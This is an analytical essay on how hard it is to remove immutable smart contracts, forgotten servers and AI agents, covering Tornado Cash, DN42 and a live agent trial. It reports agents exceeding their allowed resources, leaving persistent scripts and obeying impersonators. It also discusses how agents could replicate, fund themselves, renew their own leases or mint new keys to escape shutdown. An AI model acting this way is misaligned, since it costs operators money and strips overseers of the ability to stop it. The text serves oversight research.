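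The U.S. Department of the Treasury imposed the sanctions because of money laundering. Its press release, *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), says criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019. That included over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team, more than $96 million from a second theft, and at least $7.8 million from a third. These three sums come to about $559 million, or 8% of the $7 billion. The release does not account for the rest, and the total may well include lawful deposits. One of the people who later sued over the sanctions had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers.

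Still, half a billion dollars from three thefts is a serious matter, and the sanctions had considerable effects. The website went offline. GitHub removed the project's source code and suspended the developers' accounts, then restored the code in September after OFAC explained that people could still read and discuss it. Companies that connect wallets to Ethereum blocked requests to the listed addresses. Circle, which issues the dollar-backed token USDC, froze about $75,000 of it at those addresses. It could do that because USDC is a mutable contract and Circle holds the key, but nobody could freeze the ether in the pools.

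| Part of Tornado Cash | Who could change it | Effect of sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Website | The people who ran it | Went offline |
| Relayers | Each relayer | Could stop serving users |
| Relayer registry and voting contracts | Holders of a token called TORN, or the developers | Their managers could in theory disconnect them |
| Pools | Nobody | None on the code; fewer people used them |

According to the Treasury's press release, the goal of sanctions is "to bring about a positive change in behavior". That makes sense for the people who ran the website or worked as relayers, but sanctions could not change how the pools behaved, because their code already determined every response. The pools kept accepting deposits from anyone, including the hackers the sanctions were aimed at.

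The sanctions also affected people who had done nothing wrong. Americans with money in a pool now needed a licence to withdraw it. Willett noted that an Ethereum user cannot refuse an incoming payment, so anyone could send ether through Tornado Cash to an American's public address and possibly put that person in breach of the sanctions without their knowledge.

### Can the government block property that nobody owns?

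Six users sued the Treasury. The main law behind the sanctions, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, lets the president block "any property" in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A district court in Texas sided with the government, finding that Tornado Cash was an entity, that its contracts were property, and that the organisation running it had an interest in them because it earned fees.

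On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that decision. It had to decide only whether the immutable contracts were property. Using dictionaries from the time of the Act, Willett found that property was something a person could own, and that owners can normally keep others from using what they own. Nobody can keep anyone from using the pools, so he concluded that the contracts were not property. He added that the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money with the sanctions in force.

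The government argued that OFAC's own regulations define property to include "contracts of any nature" and "services of any nature". It said the developers had made a standing offer to the public, which a user accepted by making a deposit. The district court had compared this to a vending machine. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can refill, move or unplug it. A legal contract also needs at least two parties, and a user of an immutable pool has no counterparty. He held that the code is a tool used to perform a service, rather than a service itself, because it works without human effort.

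The argument about fees was harder to settle. After the developers gave up control of the pools, they set up an organisation in which holders of TORN tokens could vote on new projects and optional features but could not change the pools. Relayers pay a fee on most withdrawals to holders who have locked up their tokens to vote, so some people do earn money when others use Tornado Cash. The court answered that the fee comes from the relayer registry, which is optional and can be changed, and that the pools pay nobody. The government had also produced no evidence that any foreign national had locked up tokens.

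The ruling gives developers an awkward incentive to destroy their administrator keys, because doing so may leave the government with nothing to block. Willett recognised "the real-world downsides of certain uncontrollable technology" but said that it was for Congress to fix the law. He didn't need to dispute that the order had discouraged law-abiding Americans. The order could have that effect even if nobody controlled the code, but the Act authorises the blocking of property, and the court found none.

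The ruling is limited in two ways. *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, an analysis by the law firm BCLP, points out that many organisations of this type keep some control over their software, and the court's reasoning would not seem to protect them. The court also took no position on whether Tornado Cash was an "entity". Government lawyers stressed both limits when the case went back to Texas, according to *A Whirlwind of Change*, a note by the law firm Paul Hastings.

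On 21 March 2025 the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list. Its explanation, quoted in Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*, cited a review of the "novel legal and policy issues" that such sanctions raise, and so presented the removal as the administration's own choice. The same day, the government told the Texas court in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2025) that the case was moot. The users objected because the Treasury could relist a name it had removed voluntarily. In late April the district judge sided with them and ruled the listing unlawful, as MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025) reported. Keely (2025), in *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions*, described the bar on enforcing it as permanent.

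The pools ran the same code before the listing, during it and after it.

### The developers in court

Prosecutors could still pursue the people who built Tornado Cash. Dutch police arrested Pertsev in August 2022, and in May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced him to five years and four months for money laundering. He appealed. American prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023. Semenov remained under sanctions after the delisting, although OFAC (2025) dropped one of its two grounds for listing him.

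In August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but after five days of deliberation it could not agree on two other charges, conspiring to launder money and conspiring to evade sanctions. According to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*, prosecutors asked in March 2026 to retry him on both in October. The sanctions charge alleges that Storm kept operating Tornado Cash after the August 2022 listing, and prosecutors continued to pursue it even though the courts had already found that listing unlawful.

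Storm had also asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him because the evidence was legally insufficient. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* describes the hearing in April 2026, which ended without a decision. Storm's lawyers argued that Tornado Cash was a lawful business with ordinary customers, and that maintaining it did not make him an accomplice of the criminals who also used it. The prosecutors said that he had helped the launderers and profited from them. One prosecutor seemed to suggest that the many users whose money had mixed with criminal money in the pools might be liable too.

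The dispute in Storm's case is therefore over what he did after 2020. The pools needed no maintenance, but the project around them did. It had a website and investors, and it paid a cloud company to connect it to Ethereum. Prosecutors cited that company's use of a Manhattan bank to argue that the trial belonged in New York.

If Storm's conviction stands, nobody will be legally responsible for the Tornado Cash pools themselves, but a developer can go to prison for the service built around them. That may deter people from running similar services, but it doesn't help the authorities deal with a contract whose developers are anonymous, are dead, or never touched it after publishing it.

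### A contract that could not go back to a working price feed

The Tornado Cash pools are unusually self-sufficient because everything they need to count deposits and check proofs is on the blockchain. Many other contracts depend on outside information, such as the price of ether in dollars.

A lending contract, for example, lets a user deposit ether as security and borrow dollar tokens against it. The contract needs the ether's value to set the size of the loan and later to check whether the loan is still covered. A smart contract cannot get this value from a website because it can only read data from other contracts. It therefore uses a price feed, a contract that outside parties update by sending it prices. The lending contract stores the feed's address and calls whatever contract is at that address.

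On 30 August 2022, Compound, a large lending service on Ethereum, switched to a new price feed after its token holders approved the change. An error in the new feed made requests for the price of ether fail. Compound's contracts could not move ether without a price, so users could not withdraw ether they had deposited, borrow ether, or borrow against it. Compound Labs, the company that had built the service, announced the fault within hours and told users that their funds were not at immediate risk.

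The old feed still worked, so the fix was simple. But only the token holders could switch Compound back to it, and the rules that protected users from sudden changes required a review period, a vote and a further delay before any change took effect. The ether market stayed frozen for about a week.

People caused the fault and also repaired it. If Compound had been fully immutable, nobody could have installed the faulty feed. But nobody could have replaced the original feed if it had stopped, either, and the ether might have stayed in the contract permanently. Immutability protects a contract from its managers' mistakes, but it also stops them from fixing the contract when something it depends on fails.

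An adaptive agent in Compound's position would have received an error message and could have looked for another price, perhaps finding the old feed in minutes. It might also have accepted a price from a thief, because anyone who can persuade a lender that a worthless token is valuable can borrow real money against it. A contract that reads only one feed can't be tricked into using another, which is partly why lenders put up with rigid contracts.

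### "It cannot be removed, only avoided"

Tornado Cash is the best evidence for the view that people can avoid some software but cannot remove it. This is almost literally true of its pools. The US Treasury spent two and a half years trying to isolate them through sanctions, and their code is unchanged.

The lesson of Tornado Cash does not carry over to agents, because it depends on how Ethereum runs contracts. Thousands of computers keep copies of the pools and have to agree on what the code does, so the owner of any single machine can't remove or alter a pool. A language model is far too large to run that way. An agent runs on a particular host and gets its model from a particular place, and the owner of either can shut it out. If the agent runs an open-weight model, other copies of the model will survive, but deleting the agent's program and files still ends it unless it has already copied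 itself elsewhere.

Willett's reasoning would be of little use to such an agent in court either, because the server it ran on would be ordinary property with an owner. The comparison with smart contracts therefore makes agents look harder to remove than they are.

The comparison with Tornado Cash also makes agents look more predictable than they are. Anyone who can read the pool's code can work out how it will respond to any input. When OFAC listed the pools, readers of the code could tell that they would not move to new addresses or start charging more. Reading an agent's program doesn't show how it will react to a suspended account, because that depends on how the model interprets the message it receives.

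Avoiding an agent may not work either. A contract acts only when someone triggers it, so people can avoid it by sending it no transactions, although someone else can still use it to send them money they did not ask for. Sanctions on users could have an effect only because people could avoid the contract this way. An agent with an email account can write to strangers on its own initiative, so they would find it much harder to avoid.

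AI agents can also use smart contracts, and each makes up for something the other lacks. An agent that holds cryptocurrency can decide when to call a contract, pay the fee and move to a different contract if the first one fails. The contract gives the agent somewhere to keep money that no bank can close, and it works the same whether or not the caller is a person. If an agent deposits 100 ether in a Tornado Cash pool and its hosting company then deletes the agent, the ether stays in the pool. Anyone else with a copy of the password, perhaps another agent, can withdraw the ether at any time, but if the only copy was on the deleted server, nobody will ever be able to.

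## Forgotten cloud servers, and agents that start jobs of their own

Thousands of strangers' computers keep an immutable contract running, and no one can order them all to stop. A forgotten company server stays up because the company keeps paying for it. Someone rents it for a project, the project ends, and that person changes teams or leaves. Whoever inherits the account sees an unfamiliar line on a long bill. Deleting the server takes a few clicks, but the person who deletes it will be in trouble if it turns out to run the payroll, and there is no penalty for leaving it alone.

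### How many servers do nothing

The most careful count is in Koomey and Taylor's *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux* (2017). They used anonymised records from TSO Logic, a firm whose software inventories data centres. The software checked each server every five minutes for network traffic, users, connections, memory use and processor use. Koomey and Taylor called a server comatose if it had shown none of these for six months or more, active if it showed sustained activity at least 5% of the time, and idle if it fell in between.

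| Sample | Share comatose |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 physical servers in five data centres, 2014 | 30% |
| Physical servers in seven more data centres, 2015 | 23% |
| Both samples combined | 25% |
| Virtual machines, 2015 | 30% |
| Four of the 2014 data centres, before and after their owners acted | 34%, then 8% |

A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one physical server can run many of them. Cloud customers mostly rent these, so the row for virtual machines is the closest to their situation. It covers about 32,000 machines, according to Koomey's *Our newest work on comatose/zombie servers, out this week*.

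These measurements are good, but they cover only companies that had given TSO Logic access, and Koomey and Taylor urged caution until larger samples existed. They also count 5,760 fifteen-minute intervals in their six months, but that many intervals add up to only sixty days. If the software really watched for sixty days, the comatose share is somewhat too high, because a server that is used once a quarter could be counted as comatose.

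The count also misses many abandoned servers. Koomey and Taylor classed a server as comatose only if it did nothing at all. The machine running the nightly script logs in to a website, so they would have classed it as idle instead. Some of the comatose servers may be spares that somebody keeps on purpose.

The last row of the table is encouraging. Once managers saw how much money they were wasting, the share of comatose servers fell by about three-quarters in a year, while Conficker infections in a typical country fell by 37%. Some of those data centres also added servers that year, which lowers the share without any cleanup. The managers could save money by removing comatose servers and had the authority to do it, while the owners of infected home computers had no such savings to gain.

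### Agents that nobody has run for months

AI agents are now accumulating in the same way. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports figures from Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over twelve weeks. About 76% of the agents that were switched on had no recorded run in the past 60 days, and 44% had none in the past 180 days. An agent that writes a quarterly report could look dormant at 60 days but not at 180, so 44% is the better guide to how many have been abandoned.

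An agent that isn't running calls no model and costs little, but it keeps its access. About a quarter of the dormant agents could be started from outside the company through a web address that did not check who was calling. Much like a smart contract, such an agent does nothing until somebody calls it, but it then acts with the company's credentials. Tal Baron, who runs Arrakis, explained the neglect by saying that "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it".

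Surveys show a similar pattern. In a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, only 21% said their organisation had a formal process for retiring agents, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. The security company Delinea found that 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an agent's access when its session ended, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026). Arrakis and Delinea sell products for this problem, as does the company that paid for the Alliance's survey, so the exact percentages are somewhat suspect. The general picture is plausible, because Koomey and Taylor found the same thing with servers.

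### Tags, caps, keys and leases

Companies have a handful of tools for cleaning up servers, and people now propose most of them for agents as well.

**Owner tags** are labels that customers attach to servers to record who is responsible for them. They work only if whoever creates the server fills them in, and a name goes stale when that person leaves. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers software that looks for these gaps. *AWS Bill Shock Preventer* (Jamison, 2026) describes an agent that scans an account for idle resources, untagged resources and missing budget alerts, then writes the commands to clean them up. Techzine's *AWS launches FinOps Agent for cost management* covers another AWS agent, which traces a jump in costs through the log of who changed what and reports the likely owner.

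Spending caps can limit a runaway job, but many of them act late. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), Amazon's billing data can lag a day behind actual spending, and its budget tool works from that data. Thieves took the access keys of one three-person agency, which normally paid $10 to $15 a month, and ran up $14,000 of AI model use in a day. A cap can also fail because nobody is monitoring spending. Jacobs, in *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*, reports that the $1.8 million was 860% over the project's budget, which implies a budget of about $190,000, and that nobody noticed for five months.

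A spending cap works better if the system checks it before the money is spent. AWS has announced a service that does this for calls to AI models. Goldstuck, in *AWS re:Invent*, quotes the company's chief executive saying that the service enforces each budget "before a request ever gets to the model". But a budget on model calls doesn't limit what an agent spends on renting servers.

**Expiring credentials** stop working after a set time, so a forgotten program loses its access even if nobody removes it. Expiry can also break programs that are still in use. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) quotes a network administrator whose company had a major outage because an agent was using an expired credential and nobody knew. Finding the cause took a long time because the company kept almost no records of what its non-human accounts did. Such outages make permanent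 keys attractive. Arrakis found keys that never expire in 19% of the agents it examined.

The strongest safeguard is a lease, which gives a job a machine for a fixed term, such as two weeks. The system deletes the machine at the end of the term unless someone renews the lease. This reverses the incentive that protects forgotten servers, because the job ends by default and nobody has to find its owner or take the blame for switching it off.

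The meaning of a lease renewal depends on whether a person or a machine makes it. Home routers lease network addresses to devices, and a laptop typically requests an extension automatically when half its term has passed. The request shows that the laptop is still connected, but not whether anyone is using it. If a cloud lease requires a person to click a link to renew it, the click is some evidence that the person still wants the job.

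### A $6,531 scan of a hobby network

DN42 is a network that hobbyists run for practice, connecting their own machines, mostly small rented servers, with the internet's routing methods. On 9 May 2026 an account named JertLinc3522 posted a request to join, which Lan Tian (2026) reproduces in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. Lan Tian is a member of the network, and the operator tells a different story, which is public only in fragments of chat. The account introduced itself as a friendly AI agent whose user wanted an index of the network. It asked an administrator to do the registration because its instructions did not allow it to write code in shared repositories. It said it had a deadline the following week, when its AWS key would expire.

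The members told the agent to read the guide and then ask its owner for permission, and it eventually applied properly. Meanwhile, it had full access to its operator's AWS account and decided that the job needed five servers with 48 processors each, plus load balancing. InfoQ reports that it aimed to scan "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity". Members estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough.

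The agent also submitted its template for this equipment repeatedly, creating another copy of everything in it each time. The operator found out a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. They then shut the agent down. AWS later agreed to take $1,894, so "bankrupted" is a joke. According to the chat logs, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed".

The agent used a key that its operator had given it, for the job that its operator had set, and did not steal anything or resist anyone. In terms of the four capacities, it obtained far more computing than anybody had intended, but it overcame no obstacle to get it. The operator was inattentive but reachable, so this is evidence about one day without supervision, not about abandonment.

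It does show how badly an expiry date can fit the problem. The operator had given the agent a key that expired in less than two weeks, perhaps without thinking of this as a safety measure. At the same rate of spending, one week would have cost about $46,000. And when an AWS key expires, the servers started with it keep running. The agent would have lost the ability to rent more servers, but also to delete the ones it had. Those would then have become ordinary forgotten servers, running up charges that no scan justified.

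If "full access" had its usual meaning, the agent could also have created itself a new key before the old one expired. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it tried, and it told strangers that the expiry date was its deadline for finishing its work. That is mildly reassuring about its tendency to extend its own access, although the operator probably stopped it before the date could matter.

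### Nine days of conversation

*Agents of Chaos*, the two-week live trial, recorded slower and less expensive waste. Shapira and colleagues ran their agents on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat, email, memory files and a command line. Each agent had an owner with administrative control, but could change any file in its workspace, including its own instructions. The researchers, many of them strangers to the agent they were testing, tried to make the agents misbehave, and the study reports the eleven most telling cases. It therefore shows what can go wrong but is poor evidence of how often that happens.

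The looping case began with a false alarm. Two agents seemed stuck in an endless exchange, and the owner of one panicked and took it down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop.

A researcher who did not own the agent Ash first asked it to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash checked for about three minutes, with growing pauses between checks, and stopped. The researcher then asked for a check that would alter the file each time, and Ash started the two endless background scripts described earlier. When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including that the scripts would be hard to find and stop later. It left both scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

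In the third attempt, Ash contacted another agent, Flux, which mistook its own messages for those of a twin and began posting its source code to compare. Flux sorted out the confusion after about six minutes. Finally, the researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages and always add a question. The exchange lasted at least nine days. In that time they designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which no one had asked for, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for messages from Ash indefinitely.

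The exchange had used about 60,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Amazon charges $3 for a million tokens written by its Ergo model, according to Goldstuck. At that price the nine-day exchange would have cost 18 cents, and even at ten times that price it would have cost less than $2. The true figure would be higher if the count leaves out old messages that the models had to reread. Shapira and colleagues present the case as a waste of resources, but the amount of money wasted was trivial. In another test, a researcher did more damage with less effort by sending ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, which made the agent's mail server stop working.

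The scripts and the scheduled job matter more than the tokens. An adaptive agent had turned a passing request into software with fixed logic and reported success. If the owner later deletes the agent's program but keeps the machine, the scripts will keep running and no one will remember why. The DN42 agent left similar software running on a larger scale. The lessons from forgotten servers apply unchanged to what both agents left behind, but an agent can create such leftovers much faster than an employee can.

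The two cases also sort the cleanup tools, because one was fast and expensive and the other slow and nearly free.

| Tool | DN42 servers | Nine-day exchange | How an agent could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner tag | Identifies the operator, if the agent fills it in | No help, since the owners were known | Leave it blank or fill it in wrongly |
| Spending cap | Acts up to a day late, unless it blocks the purchase | Never triggers | Find another account to charge |
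| Expiring key | Stops new rentals but leaves old servers running | Ends the exchange when a key to the chat or the model lapses | Create a new key |
| Lease | Deletes the servers when the term ends | Ends the exchange when the term ends | Renew |

### Zittrain's time limit

In a 2024 Atlantic article, *We Need to Control AI Agents Now*, Jonathan Zittrain proposed that agents should wind down after a certain number of actions or a certain time, and that agents built to last should get closer scrutiny. One of his models is the "time to live" number carried by internet packets, the small units in which data travels. Each router that forwards a packet lowers the number by one, and the router that brings it to zero discards the packet, so a misdirected packet cannot circle the network forever.

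The comparison is a good one partly because routers do the counting and a packet cannot raise its own number. Whether a time limit on an agent works the same way depends on where the counter is. If it is in the agent's instruction files, an agent like those in the Shapira trial can edit it. The company that runs the model could keep the count instead, since every step the agent takes passes through its servers. When an agent uses an open-weight model on its own machine, no such company is involved, and the strength of the limit depends on the machine's owner.

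The same goes for the recurring payments that Zittrain favours. If the agent holds the card or earns the money itself, a paid bill no longer shows that a person is in touch with the program.

Zittrain has kept working on the question. In March 2026 he and Josh Joseph held a two-day workshop at Harvard on infrastructure for agents, according to its host, the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

### Identifiers, registries and standards

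*Visibility into AI Agents*, a paper by Alan Chan and co-authors that Lawfare recommends alongside the interview, proposes monitoring, activity logs, and identifiers that would show when an agent is involved in an interaction and which agent it is. A registry would link each identifier to a person or organisation. For cleanup, this would serve the same purpose as an owner tag, but outsiders could use it too. If an agent was sending unwanted requests to a website, the site's operator could find out whom to contact.

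Most companies are a long way from this. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes another Cloud Security Alliance survey, in which 228 professionals could give more than one answer. Only 36% said that their organisation gave agents their own identities, while 43% said it used shared accounts and 31% said it let agents operate as a human user. Revoking a shared account to remove one agent also cuts off everything else that uses it. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket recommends one key per agent, so that a company can tell which agent is running up charges and disable only that one.

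A registry entry can outlive the thing it describes, though. About two months before JertLinc3522 appeared, another agent correctly registered a network in DN42's registry, but the network never connected to anything. Making entries expire could fix this, but it again raises the question of who renews them. If an agent renews its own entry, the registry shows that the agent is running, which anyone dealing with it already knows.

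Identifiers still matter, because without them nobody can tell who made a renewal. When an agent uses an employee's login, its renewals look the same in the log as the employee's.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Shapira and colleagues list its priorities as agent identity, authorization and security. Renewal belongs under authorization, the rules for what an identified agent may do. A standard could require separate permissions for an agent to extend its own term or issue itself a new key, so that it would not get them automatically with its other permissions. A standard that covered only identity would not stop identified agents from renewing themselves.

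### Who can press renew

It is hard to keep an agent from renewing its own lease, because agents increasingly handle the channels through which people renew things. Suppose a company's lease system emails the owner a renewal link every two weeks. The agents in the Shapira trial answered routine emails by themselves and passed only the odd or suspicious ones to a human. A renewal notice is routine, so an agent that looks after its owner's mailbox might click the link simply to clear the mailbox, even if it had no interest in its own survival. The lease would then go on for years, and the records would show the owner renewing it on time.

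Chat is no safer. In another of the trial's cases, a researcher changed their display name to match an agent's owner's. In the usual channel, the agent checked the underlying account number and was not fooled. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and complied with orders to shut down and delete files. If an agent accepted renewals the same way, a stranger could keep it running by copying its owner's name.

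Even a person with the power to renew a job may use it carelessly. Someone with fifty renewals to approve each month will approve all fifty, as the accounts department did with the company card. People also bypass approval steps that slow them down. In Delinea's survey, 76% of employees said they had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems. A person's click is therefore only weak evidence that someone wants the job, but a click by the agent is no evidence at all. Requiring the person to write down what the job is for would make the evidence somewhat stronger, though it would annoy everyone.

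Limits are more dependable when they are set one level above the agent. InfoQ recommends giving each agent a separate AWS account inside the company's larger one. The company can then forbid large servers, and even an agent with full access to its own account cannot lift the ban. A lease on the whole account would also solve the problem of leftovers, because when the term ended the company could shut down everything in it, including servers and scripts that nobody knew the agent had started. With such a lease, every copy the DN42 agent created would have expired on the same day.

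That boundary holds only for what is inside the account. If an agent opens an account with another provider, the new account is outside its operator's lease. The agents in the Shapira trial got email accounts from an outside company, but in early 2026 they needed a lot of human help to do it.

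## Agents that pay for their own computing

An agent that opens an account with another hosting company no longer depends on its operator's lease, but the new company will send a bill. A self-funding agent pays for its own computing with money it earns or holds, so it could keep running until the money ran out.

### Earning, moving and changing

Qu and colleagues' self-sovereign agent keeps itself running without human involvement by earning money, moving between hosts and changing itself. On their scale, each of these mechanisms adds a level above Level 1, where the agent uses its operator's accounts.

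An agent reaches Level 2 when it controls money, can buy services with it, and earns at least as much as it spends. It still runs on one machine, which the hosting company can shut down no matter how much money the agent has.

At Level 3 the agent can rent a second machine, copy over its program, keys and memory, and start the copy, all with everyday programming tools. Qu and colleagues call the resulting family of copies a lineage. It survives if new copies start faster than people remove old ones (λ_spawn > λ_takedown in the paper's notation).

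Level 4 adds self-modification. The agent tracks its profits, failures and banned accounts, proposes a change to its own code or strategy, tests it, and goes back to the old version if the new one does worse.

Qu and colleagues assume that the developer sets the goal, such as earning money or staying in operation, and that the agent changes only its methods. Such an agent could still be doing what its developer asked years after the developer stopped caring.

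Whether anyone can stop the agent by cutting off its money depends on who holds the wallet. If all the copies share one wallet with the developer, the developer can stop them by emptying it. If each copy keeps its own wallet and sends part of its surplus to the developer, the developer profits but has less control. If the copies keep everything, the developer has neither profit nor control. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay developers to come first. If they are right, most early self-funding agents will have someone who profits from them and whom the authorities can try to find.

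### A month's budget

The condition for Level 2 is that expected income over some period at least equals operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is expected revenue, and the costs are C_inf for running the model, C_tool for outside tools and paid services, C_cloud for the server and storage, C_tx for transaction fees, and C_retry for failed attempts.

Qu and colleagues cite the developer's estimate that running an agent on MiniMax M2.5, a cheap Chinese model, costs about $1 an hour. That estimate applies only to some configurations. A $5-a-month server would be enough for the agent, because the model runs elsewhere. The amounts for tools and fees below are guesses.

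| Monthly cost | Running all the time | Running one hour a day |
|---|---|---|
| Model, at $1 an hour | $720 | $30 |
| Small rented server | $5 | $5 |
| Outside tools and services | $20 | $20 |
| Transaction fees | $5 | $5 |
| Total | $750 | $60 |

Failed attempts lower the income in this budget. They have no separate row in the table because an hourly price already includes the hours an agent wastes.

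An agent that runs all month therefore has to earn about $1.04 an hour, a small fraction of what a person in a rich country would charge. The difficulty is in getting paid at all. Suppose a freelance job pays $100 on success and nothing on failure, and takes the agent five hours, which cost it $5.20. It breaks even if it succeeds at least 5.2% of the time. The best agents in the 2025 benchmark of freelance projects succeeded about 2.5% of the time, so they would have lost money on such jobs. A better model that cost $10 an hour would have to succeed about half the time. (This assumes that there is always another client waiting, and that a marketplace doesn't ban an agent that fails nineteen jobs in twenty.)

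The right-hand column may matter more than the left. The forgotten program in Zittrain's example started with $500. Without any income, that would last 20 days at $750 a month and more than eight months at $60 a month. Qu and colleagues make a similar point about earning, that an agent needs only to cover its costs with one kind of work and doesn't have to make a profit continuously or at every kind. An agent with little money can also save most of it by doing less, while an employee would still have to pay rent.

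An agent that earns enough to cover its costs could still take months to save for a copy of itself. Qu and colleagues cite one developer's claim that his agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If that income continued, it would come to about $857 a month, or $107 more than the full-time budget of $750. If the agent gave each new copy one month's costs to start with, saving that amount would take seven months. The agent and its copies would grow in number only if people removed, on average, fewer than about one in seven of them each month.

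That is a fairly low threshold by the standards of the Conficker cleanup, which removed about 4% of infections a month in a typical country. But hosting companies watch their machines more closely than the owners of infected home computers did. The income would probably fall too, because every copy would be writing blog posts for the same readers. A developer's report of one good week for his own project is also weak evidence of steady income.

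### What cryptocurrency adds

A program isn't a person or a company, so it would have trouble passing a bank's identity checks. A cryptocurrency wallet needs only a pair of cryptographic keys, which any program can generate. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2026) describes what else an agent gains from using cryptocurrency.

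Nobody can freeze a cryptocurrency wallet or reverse a payment from it. Wallet addresses are not tied to names, so investigators may be unable to tell which agent made a payment, or whether the payer was an agent at all. An agent can also buy from people who have no reason to trust it by locking the payment in a smart contract that releases the money when the work is done. The seller doesn't need to know that the buyer is a program.

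In an example from Marino and Juels, someone tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, and the agent publishes a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. If the agent were shut down, the scheme would keep running and could take money from new victims. The agents in the Shapira trial also left small scripts behind, but the agents' owners could delete those.

An agent becomes easier to stop when it spends its money. Regulators concentrate on exchanges, which swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money and usually have to check their customers' identities. Marino and Juels list ways around these checks, such as using exchanges in countries with lax rules. Some companies that sell access to language models, such as OpenRouter, take cryptocurrency directly, so the agent could avoid exchanges altogether, but these companies can still close its account.

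The type of cryptocurrency an agent holds also matters. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research consortium Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), covers x402, a system that lets a website charge a program a small sum for each request. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a web error code that browsers hardly ever used. People found it too tiresome to decide whether each page was worth a few cents, but an agent can decide instantly. Payments through x402 and similar systems are overwhelmingly in stablecoins, tokens whose issuers hold their value at one dollar. Stablecoins suit an agent whose bills are in dollars, but the main issuers can and do freeze them, as Circle did to the tokens at Tornado Cash's addresses. An agent that holds ether avoids that risk, but a fall in ether's price could leave it unable to pay for its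 server.

### Unstoppable agents

Allen and colleagues call agents that cannot be shut down "unstoppable autonomous agents". Someone might release one on purpose, or an ordinary service agent might escape from its test environment and copy itself. Their review describes abilities that such an agent would need, but no agent that has them all.

Models mostly fall short at moving between hosts. Allen and colleagues cite tests in which models made working copies of themselves on the same machine. In tests by Black and colleagues, models could rent servers and write self-spreading programs, but could not complete the whole process on outside infrastructure. Identity checks were a particular obstacle. Newer models may do better at this, although greater capability alone doesn't make it easier to pass a check that requires a passport.

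Some developers hope to protect agents from their hosts by using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read or alter. An agent running there could hold the key to its wallet without the host being able to take it. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS, a popular toolkit for building such agents, and the Oasis blockchain network that lets developers run agents this way. But the owner can still unplug the machine, which nobody can do to a smart contract.

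Allen and colleagues suggest building limits into the blockchain services that agents use. Spending caps would restrict an agent in advance, and automatic "circuit breakers" would suspend its permissions if it suddenly began spending much faster. They think reputation systems are too slow, since an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm. Marino and Juels add that many safeguards have to be in place before an agent gets access to cryptocurrency. A developer who wants an agent to be unstoppable would leave them out.

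Since 2013 the US Treasury's financial crime agency has regulated businesses that exchange virtual currency, but not people who only use it. An agent that pays other agents from its own wallet looks like a user, so these rules may not cover it. Prosecutors in the Tornado Cash case argued that Roman Storm was responsible because he kept working on the service. Allen and colleagues ask who the operator would be if an agent did that work, which is unclear under current law.

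### What deployed agents have earned

The best-known agent with a wallet is Truth Terminal, a chatbot. Someone gave it a wallet containing a token called $GOAT and told it about the token. It began promoting $GOAT, and the tokens in its wallet rose in value to more than $1 million. On paper, that would pay for more than a century of computing at $750 a month. But the tokens were valuable because people were excited about them, and selling a large share would probably have lowered the price. The chatbot had also relied on people to provide the wallet and the token.

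Qu and colleagues say that most projects in which agents pay for their own computing depend on a single source of income, typically issuing "meme coins", tokens that have value only while they are popular. These projects include Truth Terminal and Spore.fun, where agents compete and reproduce in a shared environment. A change in one platform's rules could cut off all of a project's income.

Marino and Juels cite an estimate that as many as a million agents already use blockchains, and a report that tokens connected with AI agents were once worth more than $70 billion in total. Neither figure is much evidence that any agent pays for its own computing, because an agent can use a blockchain while its owner pays for everything.

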